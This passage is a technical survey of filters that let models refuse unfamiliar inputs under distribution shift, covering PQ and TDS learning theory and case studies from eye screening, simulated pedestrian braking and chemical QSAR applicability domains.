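The binomial and conformal bounds depend on labelled examples that resemble future inputs. A team that takes its model to a new hospital often has no labels from there and doesn't know how the patients differ. In that case, no filter can guarantee anything about the model's answers without further assumptions. Strong assumptions make guarantees possible, but they involve trade-offs.

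### Two worlds with the same training data

A filter built from the labelled data alone cannot guarantee that every accepted answer is right unless it rejects every unlabelled input. Suppose it accepts an unlabelled photograph that could show either a cat or a dog, and the labelled data would be the same in both cases. The team would then build the same model and filter in both cases, and the system would give the same answer, which would be wrong in at least one of them. The argument applies to any unlabelled input the filter accepts, however ordinary the input looks.

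A bound on the average error rate still holds despite this argument as long as inputs keep coming from the same source, because any one photograph rarely comes up. Under an unknown distribution, a photograph that the model gets wrong might come up constantly. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who finds a single mistake can repeat it. The same thing can happen without an attacker, and their example is a model trained on lung scans from before 2019 that then receives a cluster of COVID-19 scans. Each scan may look normal by itself even though the cluster is suspicious.

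Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, use a more drastic pair of worlds in a proof. In both, the test inputs come from the training distribution. The labels follow the training rule in one world and are all reversed in the other. A check that reads only inputs must behave the same way in both. It should accept in the first world, where nothing has changed, so it also accepts in the second, where a model with a 2 per cent error rate becomes wrong 98 per cent of the time. The researchers call this case contrived, but it shows that a guarantee needs some assumption linking the old labels to the new ones.

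### Answering only where the possible rules agree

Most of this theory assumes that one fixed rule produces the right answers both in training and in use, and that the rule belongs to a known class, such as all rules that split the inputs with a straight line. These assumptions exclude most of the alternative worlds.

For example, a machine might be safe only when its pressure lies within one unbroken range. The training data contain unsafe readings at 1, 2 and 9 and safe readings at 4, 5 and 6. The safe range must then include everything from 4 to 6, start above 2 and end below 9. The next table compares a filter that uses this knowledge with a simple distance check, which accepts any reading within 2 units of a training reading.

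| New reading | Answers still possible | Distance check | Filter based on possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | Safe | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | Safe or unsafe | Accept | Refuse |
| 7.5 | Safe or unsafe | Accept | Refuse |
| 40 | Unsafe | Refuse | Accept |

The distance check gets two kinds of input wrong. It accepts readings of 3 and 7.5, which are close to the training data, but the data do not settle their answers. It refuses a reading of 40, although the data do settle that answer, because no unbroken range could include 40 and leave out 9. But the other filter depends entirely on the assumption that the range is unbroken. If the gauge is broken, a reading of 40 does not indicate the pressure, and the filter still accepts it.

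A system that answers only when all remaining rules agree never makes a mistake while the assumption holds. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied this strategy in 2010 under the name perfect selective classification. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) explains that it has the highest coverage of any method that never errs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) notes that only abstentions are then left to measure. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) analyses guarantees of this kind for arbitrary new test distributions.

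The filter can refuse inputs very often. If all the training readings had been unsafe, a narrow safe range could lie in any gap between them, so the filter would have to refuse every new reading that did not exactly match an old one. Jyrki Kivinen showed in 1990 that even for rectangles, with training and test inputs spread evenly over the same space, avoiding all errors with few refusals takes exponentially many examples.

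### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues allow a few errors and add one more ingredient, a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new source. They call the result PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q is the new one. Q can be any distribution at all. If f is the true rule and h is the model, a PQ learner must satisfy both of these conditions with high probability:

refusals on P: Pr[x is refused] ≤ ε, for x drawn from P

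errors on Q: Pr[x is accepted and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from Q

The limit on refusals applies to the old distribution, P, even though the system will run on the new one, Q. A fixed limit on Q would not make sense, because the system ought to refuse nearly everything if Q has nothing in common with P. The share refused on Q is at most the share refused on P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of inputs. If a tenth of the inputs come from a new source and the rest still come from P, refusals rise by at most 10 percentage points.

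Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a model h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If that rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, refuse all inputs where the two differ, and repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever the filter still accepts.

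In the pressure example, suppose the model calls readings from 4 to 6 safe. Of 100 unlabelled test readings, 60 lie between 4 and 6, 35 lie in the uncertain gaps on either side, and 5 lie above 9. The tolerance ε is 5 per cent. The search finds a rule that calls everything from just above 2 to just below 9 safe. This rule fits all the training data and disagrees with the model on 35 test readings, so the filter refuses the readings in both gaps. A second search finds no disagreement, and the system answers the other 65 readings.

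If only 3 of the 100 test readings had fallen in the gaps, the largest possible disagreement would have been 3 per cent, and Rejectron would have accepted every reading, with at most 3 errors. Rejectron also works when the training data contain no safe readings. The model then labels every reading "unsafe", and the filter rejects only the gaps that contain more than the tolerated share of test readings.

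The proof that few errors get through starts from the fact that the true rule f is in the class and agrees with the training labels, so the search covers it. If the filter accepted inputs on which the model was wrong, and these made up more than a share ε of the test inputs, f would disagree with the model on all of them and the search could not have stopped. Refusals on P stay low because the filter never refuses a training input, and new inputs from P resemble those. Detectron, the alarm for harmful shift, uses a similar search for disagreement, but it tests a whole batch and has no such proof for neural networks.

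The guarantee limits the residual hazard but not the accepted error rate. In the example, a residual hazard of 5 errors per 100 readings could mean 5 errors among 65 accepted answers, which is an accepted error rate of 7.7 per cent.

The guarantee also takes a lot of data. With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that refusals on P are at most ε* and errors on Q at most 2ε*, where:

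ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ranges on a line, d is 2. At 95 per cent confidence, limiting refusals to 5 per cent and errors to 10 per cent takes nearly 80,000 labelled readings and as many unlabelled ones. Easy cases may need less data. But the team proves that for some classes no method can do much better, and that halving the target takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning.

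Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets, each half ordinary letters. The other half of the first set was capital letters. The other half of the second was 3,000 near-copies of each of eight images that a classifier had got wrong, with one pixel slightly altered in each copy. Their filter was a second classifier, trained to tell training images from test images, and it refused the images that looked most like test images. At a suitable threshold, it refused few ordinary letters and let few errors through on either set. SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in reject option, handled the capitals well, with an error rate of 0.81 per cent, but failed on the near-copies because its filter does not use the test inputs. The team used the true labels to plot results for many thresholds,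 so the experiment shows that a good threshold existed, but finding it without labels is harder.

A classifier that separates training inputs from test inputs isn't always enough to decide which inputs to reject. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give an example with four points in a plane, where every rule is a straight line through the origin. The training inputs are (1, 0), which is positive, and (−1, 0), which is negative. The test inputs also include (0, 1) and (0, −1). Tilting a vertical line slightly one way or the other changes the labels of the two new points but not the old ones, so the filter must reject the new points and keep the old. But any line through the origin puts (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on opposite sides, so rejecting one side rejects a training input. Rejectron avoids this problem by comparing two tilted lines and rejecting the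 points they classify differently.

Kalai and Kanade's method, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that the model calls positive from those it calls negative. Each half then contains one old point and one new point, which a line can separate. The method needs a less powerful learning procedure than Rejectron, and ordinary classifiers can approximate that procedure by heavily penalizing refusals of training inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, where abstaining means handing control to an expert.

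### Accepting or refusing a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan set an easier task in testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, as before, but it accepts or refuses the test set as a whole. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

- soundness: if it accepts, the model's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε
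- completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts

In *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos describes a hospital that has its patients' medical records but not their treatment outcomes, and wants to use a model from a hospital that has both. Checking first that the two sets of records come from the same distribution is impractical in high dimensions, because a general test needs exponentially many samples. Such a test would also flag harmless differences, as the batch tests for shift do.

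TDS learners look for a narrower kind of difference. Theorists have long known that, for a model h and a class of rules C:

error on test inputs ≤ error on training inputs + λ + discrepancy

The term λ is the lowest combined error on the training and test inputs that any single rule in C achieves. It is zero if some rule in C labels all of these inputs correctly. The discrepancy is the largest value, over all rules f in C, of the share of test inputs on which h and f differ minus the share of training inputs on which they differ. It is large only if h differs from some rule in C much more often on test inputs than on training inputs, in which case h would make many new mistakes if that rule were correct.

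Checking every rule is usually impractical. Stavropoulos notes that testing whether a general form of discrepancy is small is NP-hard even for straight-line boundaries, so no efficient method is likely to exist. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks only rules close to the trained model. This is enough if training reliably produces a model close to the true rule.

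Suppose the true boundary is a line through the origin, and training has located it to within 1 degree. The model can be wrong only on inputs within 1 degree of its own boundary, on either side. This zone covers 4 of the 360 degrees, so if the training inputs are spread evenly in all directions, about 1.1 per cent of them fall in it. The learner counts the test inputs in the zone. If they make up 1 per cent of the test set, the error rate on the whole set is at most 1 per cent, wherever the other inputs lie. If they make up 20 per cent, the learner refuses the test set.

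A different argument covers boundaries so far from the centre that all training examples have the same label, so the learner cannot infer the boundary's direction from them. Suppose the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the boundary is at least 5 standard deviations from the centre, and the model always answers "negative". If the average squared distance of the test inputs from the centre is about 1 in every direction, then at most about 1/5², or 4 per cent, of them can lie beyond the boundary. The learner can check those averages without labels. For more complicated rules, it compares averages of higher powers and products of the input features.

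The next table gives results from Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan. Here d is the number of input features, and a halfspace is a rule that splits the inputs with a flat boundary.

| Class of rules | Training inputs | Cost of TDS learning |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | Time polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All halfspaces, no label errors | Gaussian | Time d^O(log 1/ε) |
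| Decision trees of size s | Uniform over binary features | Time d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone functions | Uniform over binary features | At least 2^(0.04d) examples |
| Convex sets | Gaussian | At least 2^(0.04d) examples |

The lower bounds in the last two rows hold for large d. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about a trillion examples. Ordinary learning of these two classes takes far less, roughly 2^√d, so certifying a model on unlabelled data can be much harder than training it.

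### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning to networks that predict a number. The method compares how a set of derived features varies in the training data and in the test data. It makes no assumptions about the distribution of the test inputs, but the labels must not be too extreme. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose output changes smoothly with their input, the method runs in polynomial time if the training inputs are bounded and fairly well behaved.

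For a general class of larger networks, with two hidden layers, 16 units in the first layer and ε = 0.1, the published time bound is about 2 to the power 2,560, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is an upper limit, so a faster method may exist. The results also compare the learner only with the best network in a stated class, and they do not certify a large image network that somebody else has already trained.

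### Accepting harmless shift

Completeness doesn't require a TDS learner to accept unless the training and test distributions match exactly, and early learners could refuse over tiny differences. Suppose the square of a feature averages 1 in training. If the feature has a value of 1,000 in one test input in 10,000, this average rises to about 101. A learner that compares the averages would refuse the whole test set, although those inputs could affect at most 0.01 per cent of its answers.

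Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, fixed this by removing outliers. Their method looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs, then refuses the inputs in the region where the square is largest, almost all of which are outliers. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains. The resulting TDS learner accepts test sets with a moderate amount of shift. Applied to individual inputs, the same method gave the first efficient PQ learners for classes such as halfspaces and decision trees, provided the training inputs are Gaussian or uniform.

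Discrepancy tests can tolerate much larger changes if the changes don't affect the model's performance. Some of the 2024 tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues accept any test distribution with a few mild properties, even one with several separate clusters. A density check would probably reject many of those inputs.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harmless shift in which training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and test inputs evenly from 0 to 1. A two-sample test would soon detect the difference. But any region's share of the test inputs is at most twice its share of the training inputs, so a model that is wrong on 1 per cent of training inputs is wrong on at most 2 per cent of test inputs if the rule that determines the correct answers stays the same. The paper's filter therefore rejects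 only regions where test inputs are heavily over-represented, and it searches for them separately among the inputs the model labels positive and those it labels negative. Earlier efficient filters of this kind compared only the inputs. Using the model's answers as well made filtering exponentially faster for some classes of functions.

### What the guarantees cost

The restrictions on the training data are unavoidable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if nothing is assumed about the training distribution, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning, even though it looks easier. There was already strong evidence that PQ learning of halfspaces is intractable in that setting, so TDS learning of halfspaces is probably intractable too. The same paper shows that if the learner can request labels for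 inputs it chooses, and does so before seeing the test set, it can learn halfspaces efficiently whatever the training and test distributions are.

Imperfect rules weaken the guarantee as well. Suppose the best rule in the class mislabels up to a share η of both the training and the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can always keep both refusals on P and errors on Q below √(η/8). If η is 2 per cent, that limit is 5 per cent. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* improves the corresponding bound for TDS learning by changing what the learner minimises in training. If the best rule is wrong on 3 per cent of inputs and there is no shift, the older guarantee allows an error rate of about 9 per cent and the new one about 6 per cent.

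Both bounds still contain λ, through which concept shift affects them. In the hypertension example, no single cut-off fits both the old and the new labels, and λ is 15 per cent. The learner still accepts inputs and its guarantee is formally correct, but how much the guarantee has weakened can't be determined without new labels.

The need for unlabelled test inputs rules out some uses. An aircraft's landing system can't wait for a batch of images before it classifies the first one. An online platform can run its filter once a day and send the refused images to a reviewer, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. They also warn against using PQ learning to make up for unrepresentative training data. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might refuse to classify images of dark-skinned people far more often. Goldwasser and colleagues would prefer that the developers collect better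 data or not use machine learning at all.

Input filters also have a theoretical limit against deliberate adversaries. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some harmful inputs can pass for harmless ones under any filter that runs in polynomial time.

For most engineers, a small number of labels from the new source will be more useful than any of these methods. If 59 randomly chosen accepted answers at the new hospital are all right, a binomial bound shows with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate among accepted answers is below 5 per cent. The bound requires no assumption about the class of rules, and it covers changes in the right answers up to the time of labelling. PQ learning and TDS learning are for cases where nobody can get those labels, perhaps because the data are private or the outcomes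 are years away.

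## Evidence from medicine, vehicles and chemistry

A filter can lower the error rate of accepted answers and still make a product worse, because someone has to handle the refused inputs. Papers on filters often omit this problem. For example, *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes filters as restricting a model to data on which its predictions are reliable. Studies of whole products can test whether those predictions are reliable and also measure the burden of handling the refused inputs.

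### Counting the whole cost

A fair test runs the same system with and without the filter on the same inputs, and follows each input to its final outcome. It counts the wrong answers that the filter accepts, the fallback's own mistakes, and the time and money that refusals use up. The average cost per input is:

cost without a filter = e · L

cost with a filter = φ · R · L + (1 − φ) · (F · L + h)

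Here e is the model's error rate without a filter, φ is coverage and R is the accepted error rate. L is the cost of a wrong answer, F is the fallback's error rate on refused inputs, and h is the cost of handling one refusal, including the delay. If r is the model's own error rate on the refused inputs, then e = φ · R + (1 − φ) · r, and the filter lowers the total cost only when:

r > F + h/L

Refusing inputs is therefore worthwhile only if the model does worse on them than the fallback, by enough to justify handling them. This is Chow's rule applied to a whole group of refusals, with a fallback that can also be wrong.

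Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with a model that is wrong about 50 of them. A filter rejects 200 patients, including 25 of those 50, and all 200 go to specialists, who are wrong 2 per cent of the time. A wrong answer costs £500 and a specialist visit costs £100. The last column shows what would happen if the clinic picked the 200 patients at random.

| | No filter | Filter | Random refusal |
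|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Wrong answers from specialists | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Accepted error rate | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Cost of wrong answers | £25,000 | £14,500 | £22,000 |
| Cost of specialist visits | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Total cost | £25,000 | £34,500 | £42,000 |

The filter cuts the error rate among accepted patients by more than a third but raises the total cost by 38 per cent. The model is wrong about 12.5 per cent of the patients the filter refuses, and the filter would save money only if that figure were above 22 per cent. If a wrong answer cost £1,000, the same filter would save a little money.

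Refusing 200 patients at random and sending them to specialists would remove six errors on average, because specialists make fewer errors than the model. Sending the 200 patients the filter refuses removes 21, so the filter's choice of patients accounts for the other 15.

The harm from each refusal can also depend on how many there are. If a specialist can see 20 patients a day and the filter refers 22, the queue grows by two patients every day and waits get longer.

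### Removing poor photographs in eye clinics

Some of the most useful medical evidence comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Screening systems often reject poor-quality photographs. This is a narrow distribution check, since developers usually train the models on sharp images.

Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested commercial software in ten Danish general practices. Staff photographed patients' eyes, and the patients later had a full examination at an eye clinic. The software was supposed to flag poor photographs but flagged none. Two experts judged 62 of the 336 photographs to be ungradable, and the team calculated accuracy with and without them. The last column and the error rates below are calculated from the published counts.

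| | All photographs | Ungradable ones removed | The removed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 336 | 274 | 62 |
| Missed disease | 5 of 19 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 4 |
| False alarms | 31 of 317 | 29 of 259 | 2 of 58 |
| Error rate | 10.7% | 11.7% | 6.5% |

Rejecting the ungradable photographs raised sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that the software detected, from 73.7 to 80.0 per cent. It also raised the overall error rate, because the software had erred less often on those photographs than on the others. Rejecting photographs at random would have given a slightly lower error rate.

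But if a missed case is more than about three and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the software did more harm per photograph on the removed images than on the rest. Most doctors would probably weigh a missed case more heavily than that. However, the rise in sensitivity depends on only four diseased eyes, two of which the software had missed, and the confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap almost completely.

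*Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care* (Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit at an eye hospital in Mexico City. The study tested a tool that looks for signs of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The tool measures how much of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is taken up by the hollow at its centre. A separate network first checks whether the photograph is good enough.

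With the quality check on, the tool assessed 61.6 per cent of patients, and its result was correct for 88.6 per cent of those the team could score. With the check off, it assessed 96.8 per cent and was correct for 83.3 per cent. These accuracy figures cover different patients, so the team also split the results without the check by image quality. The tool was wrong for 13.5 per cent of patients with good enough photographs and 23.3 per cent of the others. The check therefore rejected patients for whom the tool was more often wrong.

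Whether refusing these photographs helped depends on the fallback. At this hospital, first-year residents examine new patients, and they were wrong about 17.1 per cent of the patients whose photographs had passed. If they did equally well on the refused patients, r − F would be about 6 percentage points, and a refusal would be worthwhile only if it were less than about 6 per cent as bad as a wrong answer. The residents might do worse on the refused patients, who often have other eye disease. But they might also do better than the tool, because they examine the eye itself and recorded a measurement for 95.4 per cent of patients.

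Some of the refused photographs cannot be included in the calculation. The team scored the tool against measurements by three ophthalmologists, who could provide them for only 78.6 per cent of patients. The other patients had no agreed reference measurement, so the tool's error rate on them is unknown. It agreed less closely with the residents on those patients (a correlation of 0.378, against 0.537 where the photographs were good enough), which suggests that it may have made larger errors. A filter's benefit on the very worst inputs is hard to measure because they often lack a reference measurement.

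A refusal can itself be informative. The same tool also checks for retinal disease, but it could not assess 9.2 per cent of patients because their photographs were poor. The residents found cataracts in about a quarter of these patients, and bleeding inside the eye or a detached retina in another 15 per cent. A clinic that dropped them from screening would miss people who need care.

The developers combine poor photographs with the patient's age and symptoms to flag a possible clouding of the eye. This method flagged 49 patients, and the residents diagnosed cataracts in 14 of them. The residents also diagnosed cataracts in 26 patients it had not flagged.

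Other medical studies report how well a filter detects unusual inputs, but not how filtering affects the reliability of the accepted answers. For example, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* reports an AUROC of 0.960 for distinguishing foreign tissue slides from familiar ones.

Automatic quality scores can also disagree with experts. In *Performance of intraoperative artificial intelligence-assisted label-free stimulated Raman histology*, a study of brain tumour images made during surgery, neuropathologists judged 31.4 per cent of 382 images to be of low quality. A network marked a median of 32.7 per cent of the area as poor in those images and 8.9 per cent in the others. The interquartile ranges of the two groups overlapped, so any threshold on the network's score would reject some images the experts could read or accept some they could not.

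### What refusals cost in Thai clinics

Researchers in the Danish and Mexican studies calculated the effect of filtering afterwards. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a filter in clinical use for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that were using a Google system to screen for diabetic retinopathy.

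*Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a system that assessed photographs taken by nurses. Nurses had previously sent the photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for a result. The system could give one in under ten minutes, and its accuracy in earlier tests was above 90 per cent. Google's developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse photographs below a certain standard. It refused more than a fifth of the nurses' images, which were often taken in poor light by nurses photographing dozens of patients an hour.

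Each refusal sent a patient to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a photograph to get it accepted. They were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a refused photograph and thought the extra appointment was unnecessary.

Clinics in Thailand used the system because retinal specialists were scarce. The country had 200 of them for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aimed to screen 60 per cent of those people every year. If clinics nationwide had met that target and referred a fifth of the patients because of poor photographs, each specialist would have had 2,700 extra appointments a year, or about 11 every working day.

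The team changed the fallback by having eye specialists review each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). In the cost formula, this lowers h without changing the filter. The other remedies under discussion were to let nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases and to make the model better at reading imperfect images.

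Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that the share of images refused in the Thai programme ranged from 8 to 39 per cent.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a larger group of 7,651 Thai patients screened at clinics between late 2018 and early 2020. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. Regional specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The result is good evidence about the programme as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the filter's contribution.

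None of these eye studies randomly assigned clinics or patients to screening with or without the filter. Such a trial could switch the filter on or off by clinic or by week, then count missed disease, unnecessary referrals and missed appointments in both groups, including among patients whose photographs the filter rejected.

### A braking system that relied on its check

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK and published a complete safety case for its machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, on a rural road with a single pedestrian or object at a time.

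When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around anything it recognises as one. An autoencoder then checks whether the contents of the box are in distribution by rebuilding them and measuring how far the result differs from the original. It has learned to rebuild familiar pedestrians, so a large difference suggests that the box contains something else, and SMIRK does not brake.

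The team identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but the driver can still brake in that case. The driver has almost no chance to intervene in ghost braking, so they set a limit of one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. In the final tests, the network alone made 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images and met the limit only with the out-of-distribution check, so the safety argument depends on that check.

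Engineers who had not developed the model ran those final tests on separate data. The table gives the counts within 80 metres, and its last row is calculated from them.

| | Network alone | Network and check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Share of accepted detections that were false | 0.22% | 0.015% |

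The check rejected all the decoys, which were cones, pyramids and other basic shapes. Most of the 23 remaining false detections were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, so braking for them would have been right. The false share of accepted detections fell by a factor of 14, but the total number of mistakes rose from 540 to 2,995 because the check caused nine missed pedestrians for every false detection it prevented.

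That ratio depends on the mix of images. Only 3 per cent of the test images had no pedestrian. Across all distances, the check prevented a false detection in about 7 per cent of those images and caused a miss in about 1.4 per cent of the images with pedestrians. If the two kinds of image had been equally common, it would have prevented about five false detections for every miss it caused. Real roads have far more other objects than pedestrians, but those objects are also far more varied than the simulator's few shapes, so neither ratio can be applied to real traffic.

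According to the published counts, all 2,762 new misses were within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to react. About 92 per cent involved male figures, whose miss rate rose from 0.08 to 3.8 per cent over all distances, while the rate for female figures hardly changed. The team had allowed a miss rate of 7 per cent within 50 metres, and the average of 3.2 per cent met that limit. But if male and female figures were equally common at that range, the rate for male figures there was about 9 per cent.

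In the team's earlier internal tests, the check added only 20 misses. Images from the same simulated scene are very similar, so the 2,762 new misses may come from a small number of scenes or figures that the autoencoder happened to reconstruct badly.

Two design choices affected how much harm a mistaken rejection could do. The autoencoder could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders at close range, so the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in later images. This stops a rejected pyramid from triggering the brakes later, but it also means that SMIRK never corrects a mistaken rejection of a pedestrian, which leaves the driver as the only fallback.

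Borg and colleagues also found that what the autoencoder could detect depended on how much of the camera image it received. With the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the decoys, which were a tiny part of the picture. Cropping the image to the detected object solved that problem, but the crop contains much less of the surrounding scene.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 to 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a decoy. The results are encouraging, but even if the 25 scenarios had been drawn at random, 25 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11 per cent. Every run included the out-of-distribution check, so there are no matching runs without it for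 comparison. Guerin and colleagues made that comparison for their simulated car.

### Predicting a car's mistakes in advance

Researchers have also used similar checks to predict when a self-driving car is about to fail. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested a monitor called SelfOracle in a simulator. SelfOracle uses autoencoders to measure how unfamiliar the camera images are and tracks this over time. It predicted 77 per cent of failures, such as collisions and leaving the road, up to six seconds in advance.

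A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 90 metres in six seconds, which is enough for a safe stop in many situations. A prediction test can therefore show that a useful warning is possible, but not that the car would be safer, because that depends on what the car does with each warning and how many warnings are false. A monitor that reads ten images a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 images would interrupt the journey about every 17 minutes.

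### What aviation and road-vehicle rules ask for

Dario and colleagues cite machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that adopts the idea of an operational design domain. They also cite EASA on the need to monitor for out-of-distribution inputs and to collect training data that represents the design domain. These demands concern inputs, so a developer could check every input and still see no improvement in the error rate on accepted inputs, as in the runway study.

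The main standard on this subject for road vehicles is ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). SOTIF covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, whereas older standards cover faults such as a broken sensor. Most mistakes by neural networks are the kind SOTIF covers. Developers who follow SOTIF test known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

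Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers on certification in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* and found that the preliminary version of SOTIF set no strict criteria for robustness to out-of-distribution inputs. The full standard followed in 2022. Borg and colleagues describe SOTIF as setting high-level requirements and leaving each developer to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

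They filled that gap with their own numerical limits and with AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. One of their requirements was that SMIRK should reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Testing only whether it rejected decoys would have given a perfect result, but they also tested against separate limits on misses and false detections, which revealed the check's drawback.

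### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists were using distribution checks long before deep learning. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from descriptors, which are numbers that describe the molecule's structure. The model's applicability domain is the set of molecules for which its predictions are supposed to be reliable.

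In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for judging QSAR models for regulatory use, including that a model should have a defined applicability domain. Under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, a company may submit a prediction in place of a laboratory test only if the substance falls within the model's domain. Falling within the domain is not enough, because the company must also show that the model is scientifically valid, that the result is adequate for its purpose and that the method is properly documented.

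The simplest domain is a range for each descriptor, for example a molecular weight between the lowest and highest in the training data. Another common measure is leverage, which comes from linear regression:

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Here x contains the new molecule's descriptors, with a 1 added for the constant term, and X contains the corresponding values for all the training molecules. Leverage is high when a molecule lies far from the centre of the training data, and it is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Its average over the training set is p/n, where p is the number of fitted coefficients and n is the number of training molecules. A common rule is to reject any molecule with leverage above 3p/n.

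If the linear model is right, the variance of a prediction's error is σ²(1 + h), where h is the molecule's leverage and σ² is the variance that the model cannot explain. With 6 coefficients and 120 training molecules, the average leverage is 0.05 and the limit is 0.15. A molecule at the limit then has a typical error only about 5 per cent larger than one with average leverage. Most of the error comes from σ², which is the same for every molecule, so refusing molecules by leverage would remove few large errors. Leverage is more useful as a warning that the linear relationship may not hold that far from the training data.

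Two molecules with nearly the same structure can also have very different activity. Chemists call such a pair an "activity cliff". A model can be badly wrong about one of the molecules even if the other was in its training set, and no measure of similarity will detect the error.

Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, compared novelty measures with confidence measures. Novelty measures flag unusual molecules without using the classifier, while confidence measures use its output. They tested both kinds with six types of classifier on ten data sets and scored them by how well they separated reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

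The classifiers' own estimates of class probability consistently did best, and most alternatives that earlier researchers had proposed did worse. Defining a domain helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where the classifier's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.9. This makes sense because an easy problem leaves few errors to remove, and on a very hard one the probabilities contain little information. The team recommended starting with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and using their class probabilities.

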